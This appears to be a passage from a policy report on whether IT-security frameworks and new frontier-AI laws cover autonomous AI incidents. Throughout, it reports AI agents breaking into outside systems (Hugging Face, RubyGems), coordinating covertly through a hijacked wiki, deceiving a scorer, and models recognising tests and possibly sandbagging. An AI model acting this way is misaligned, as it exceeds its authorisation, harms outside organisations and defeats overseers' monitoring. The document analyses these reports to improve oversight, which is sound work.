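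That is close to the worst case, and the evidence on actual behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link evaluation awareness with more refusals and inflated safety scores. The link could partly reflect the prompts, because a blatantly harmful request both looks like a test and deserves a refusal. Experiments on a model's internal activity can separate these explanations. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model became moderately more likely to help with misuse. Deception and attempts to gain power changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than its predecessors did without suppression.

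*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. Models can evidently recognise a test without acting much differently because of it, and the recognition is much better documented than the change in behaviour. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

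Unlike Volkswagen's software, these models recognise tests without being programmed to. They can also behave either better or worse when they recognise one, because a model may act worse if it believes nothing in a simulation is real.

If a model knows it is being tested, how much that weakens the evidence depends on the result. A working exploit shows that the model can write exploits, whether or not it knew it was being watched. A failure is more ambiguous, because the model might have held back. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR dealt with this when evaluating GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Good behaviour in a test is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence and needs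 support from monitoring in real use, especially since Anthropic's tests before release failed to reveal how recklessly Mythos 5 could act.

### Do developers' own thresholds cover this?

Developers reply that they already look for unplanned abilities. They run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do regardless of its intended purpose, and publish thresholds at which they promise stronger protection. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes one such threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to compress two years of progress into one.

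The Mythos Preview case supports much of this reply. Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking model, but it tested for hacking, recognised the danger and restricted access. For the first time, it also held a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use a model widely. Nothing in the IT-security frameworks would have prompted a company to do this for an ordinary software product.

But Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision against general release did not come from the policy's requirements. The company apparently could have sold the model to everyone without breaking its own published rules. It held back out of good judgement, which a competitor under commercial pressure might not share.

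The wording of a threshold, like that of a statute, can also fail to match its purpose. One Anthropic threshold applies to models that can "significantly help" certain expert teams make new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met it, because they make almost any team more productive. It applied a stricter test based on the threshold's purpose, found that Mythos Preview did not meet it, and said it would probably revise the text. This interpretation seems reasonable, since the literal reading would cover a lot of ordinary software, but Anthropic was interpreting a rule it had written to judge its own model.

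As models become too capable for existing tests to measure, that judgement rests on less evidence. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, the company's progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 around the time of Mythos Preview, depending on where the comparison started. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic still concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress. Its main reason was that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. It also attributed the gains to human discoveries, which it could not describe publicly.

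Outside evaluators can check such conclusions, but the company controls what they may publish. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had at least seen that evidence and could say where its findings depended on it, but other researchers have to take its word for what the redacted evidence showed.

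Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought to list. Anthropic gave several outside groups an early version of Mythos Preview to test as they saw fit, which is the closest thing to a search for unlisted abilities. The charity could not do this itself, so to keep its assessment current, it would need its supplier to report newly discovered abilities as promptly as software companies now report security flaws.

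## Whether the new frontier-AI laws fill the gaps

The charity could rely more on its supplier's warnings if a law required them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier models, and each requires developers to report certain incidents to the government. These laws could cover much that IT-security frameworks miss, because they did not start as lists of ways to keep intruders out. But they could still fail as older rules did if their triggers miss dangerous models or if nobody is responsible for the whole risk.

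### A product law for models still in testing

The EU's 2024 AI Act follows the pattern of European product-safety law, in which a manufacturer's duties generally begin with "placing on the market". This means supplying a product in the EU for the first time, whether sold or free. The rule works well for toys, which don't endanger children until they leave the factory, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

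The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

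In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that the Commission told her the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would include testing. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her that experts have no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing, because the Act is "product legislation". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the reporting duty applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research model it had never released.

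Both positions can be right if the company eventually sells the model and its duties then reach back to the start of training. But the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a company that keeps its most capable model for itself might never become that model's provider. In July, roughly one agent in 20 was running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell. The company's duty to report could therefore depend on which copies did the damage, even though that has no bearing on how dangerous the break-in was.

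The Act also exempts testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exemption covers an agent that gets out of a laboratory exercise and into a real company's servers.

### What OpenAI did and did not report

Under the Act, a serious incident is a malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in arguably had none of these results. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office anyway. Bastians and Herbosch think the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). The Commission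 has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though its guidance is not binding.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets firmer deadlines. They must report a cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They must then update the AI Office every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

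None of this produced a report about RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby software that OpenAI's agents infiltrated in May 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), the registry closed to new users for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files. On 11 September, independent security researchers made OpenAI's role public and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

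Whether OpenAI broke the law is less certain. Soares says the Act required the report, but Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. If the researchers are right, the episode looks like a cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting deadline. If OpenAI is right, four days of disruption at a software registry might not amount to serious harm. Either way, OpenAI was the first to judge whether the incident had to be reported, and the AI Office could not question that judgement until someone else had found evidence of the agents' activity.

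The rules do not clearly cover another episode from the spring. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI treated this as misalignment but handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and nobody has shown measurable harm, so neither the five-day nor the 15-day deadline clearly applied. The Next Web says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI reported the episode, while Euractiv says there was no report.

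The wiki was still a useful warning, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face also coordinated through a message board. If a regulator had heard about the wiki promptly, it could have asked OpenAI whether its agents were communicating anywhere else.

### What the AI Office can do now

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

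The Commission has sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, asking how they secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

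No IT-security framework includes powers like these, but a recall is poorly suited to a model that never went on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model at issue and moved to another. He wants regulators to spell out what they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company has fixed the problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient and that the AI Office mainly needs political backing, money and expertise.

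Martino Lena is more concerned about what the documents will contain. Developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes classifying such choices publicly while leaving companies free to make them differently. Anthropic made such a choice when it interpreted its own weapons threshold for Mythos Preview, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic published it.

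### Three states, one definition

The American state laws largely avoid the EU's problem with unreleased models. California's SB 53 applies to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if the company sells nothing. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, according to the text republished as Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Every three months, large developers must also send California assessments of the risks from their internal use of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

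Computing power is still a proxy. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, some dangerous models will fall below the line. The narrower part of the law, though, is its definition of harm. An analysis by the California State Assembly sets out the "critical safety incidents" that developers have to report, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) quotes the clause on deception. There are four kinds:

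1. Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime on its own, or escaping control. The law therefore explicitly covers autonomous action, unlike NIST's older catalogues.

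The July break-in shows how little a developer has to report. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack that no person had ordered, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents' deception came closest to being reportable, but they were mostly trying to fool an imagined scorer. California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

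New York and Illinois have adopted essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | As in California | As in California |
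| Reportable incidents | The four kinds above | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Internal models | Included | Largely as in California | Included, with regular risk summaries to the state |
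| Autonomous action | Only with injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference to the July break-in, because the law would not have covered it. A rule that mostly requires reports of injuries also misses evidence from malfunctions that hurt no one. Under such a rule, the University of Chicago would have had no reason to report the fuses that kept blowing on its Therac-20, although the same software fault killed two Therac-25 patients in Texas.

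Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirement starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so until then no state will oblige an outsider to check a developer's claims. If the auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, they will miss whatever that framework leaves out.

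Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his broader bill, thinks the governor should have accepted the broader one. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

There is a serious case for light rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, sees SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy without committing the state to rules that may turn out badly. That is sensible, but a law meant to gather evidence should have captured the break-in at Hugging Face. The Carnegie report also urges California to ensure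 that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

No federal law clearly fills the gaps. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

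### Who answers for an agent

A small software firm may have built the charity's agent on a frontier model, and the charity then connected it to the donor database. The three state laws cover the model's developer but not the software firm or the charity. If the agent sent the donor list to a stranger, none of the three organizations would have to report it under those laws.

British data protection law is older but covers this case better. It counts the accidental loss or disclosure of personal data as a breach, whether a person or a program caused it, and the charity might have to tell the regulator within 72 hours.

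British regulators have likewise extended their existing rules to agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, communications and data protection. In April 2026 it warned that agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). In October, UK regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce a firm's duties.

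That means a firm cannot blame its AI agent, which settles an important question without waiting for Parliament to legislate. But holding a firm responsible is of limited use if it cannot inspect the model or test it properly. Tesla's drivers were also responsible for watching the road, but that did not keep them attentive. Firms told the forum that they wanted regulators to coordinate and to tie rules to different levels of autonomy.

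Compensation is also uncertain. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Benifei discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Under the EU's product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to keep the product under control. In the United States, the computer fraud statute requires proof that somebody intentionally entered a system without authorisation, and apparently nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers.

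### Export controls in an emergency

In June, the US Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from offering its newest models by using export controls, which govern sending technology to foreigners. These controls can limit who gets access to a model, but they do not require a developer to test the model, contain it or report what it does. They also place few limits on a model that stays in the developer's own American data centre.

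The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. Its advantage is speed, since the government acted at least six months before New York's and Illinois's laws were due to take effect. But officials lifted both restrictions after informal talks, so other developers had little idea what would lead to another.

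After the July break-in, members of Congress from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Officials can use such a power only if they know something is wrong, but OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended.

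### Proposals for what remains

The new federal agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would enforce safety testing and transparency, and handle competition and data protection. A single agency could add up risks that now fall between several agencies, which nobody did with AIG's swaps. But Congress would have to pass a very broad law, and expertise would not guarantee that the agency avoided gaps, since expert agencies were involved in most of the twelve historical ones. Dickinson's objection also applies, because a new agency would start with little of the knowledge it needed. It could reduce that problem by imposing general duties first and adding detail as reports came in.

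In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed a quicker route, a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Such a body could hire people who understand the technology and update its standards without waiting for Congress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

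Other critics think the proposal is too weak. FINRA enforces federal securities law under SEC supervision, and Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that AI has no equivalent statute or supervising agency. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that supervision. Without a statute, an AI version of FINRA would leave developers to define what counts as wrongdoing on their part.

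Mandatory outside testing would give regulators evidence that did not come from the developer alone, but it has two weaknesses that more funding would not fix. Models can often recognise a test, so good behaviour in one is weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Testing required only before release would also come too late for models that companies use internally. Any such rule would need to set security requirements for containing models during tests, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time.

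GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that developers report near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the serious ones. It also recommends requiring companies to preserve specified data and trying out legal protection for those that report early and candidly. The NTSB's work on Autopilot is a good precedent for independent investigation. Legal protection is riskier, because a careless company could use it to avoid penalties.

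Companies could also bury officials in trivial reports. In its September review, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts but found only four serious incidents, so a duty to report every sign of internet access would be useless. If companies instead had to report whenever an agent entered or took over an outside system without permission, Anthropic would have filed four reports. That rule would also have covered the German wiki and Hugging Face cases, whether or not anyone could show serious harm.
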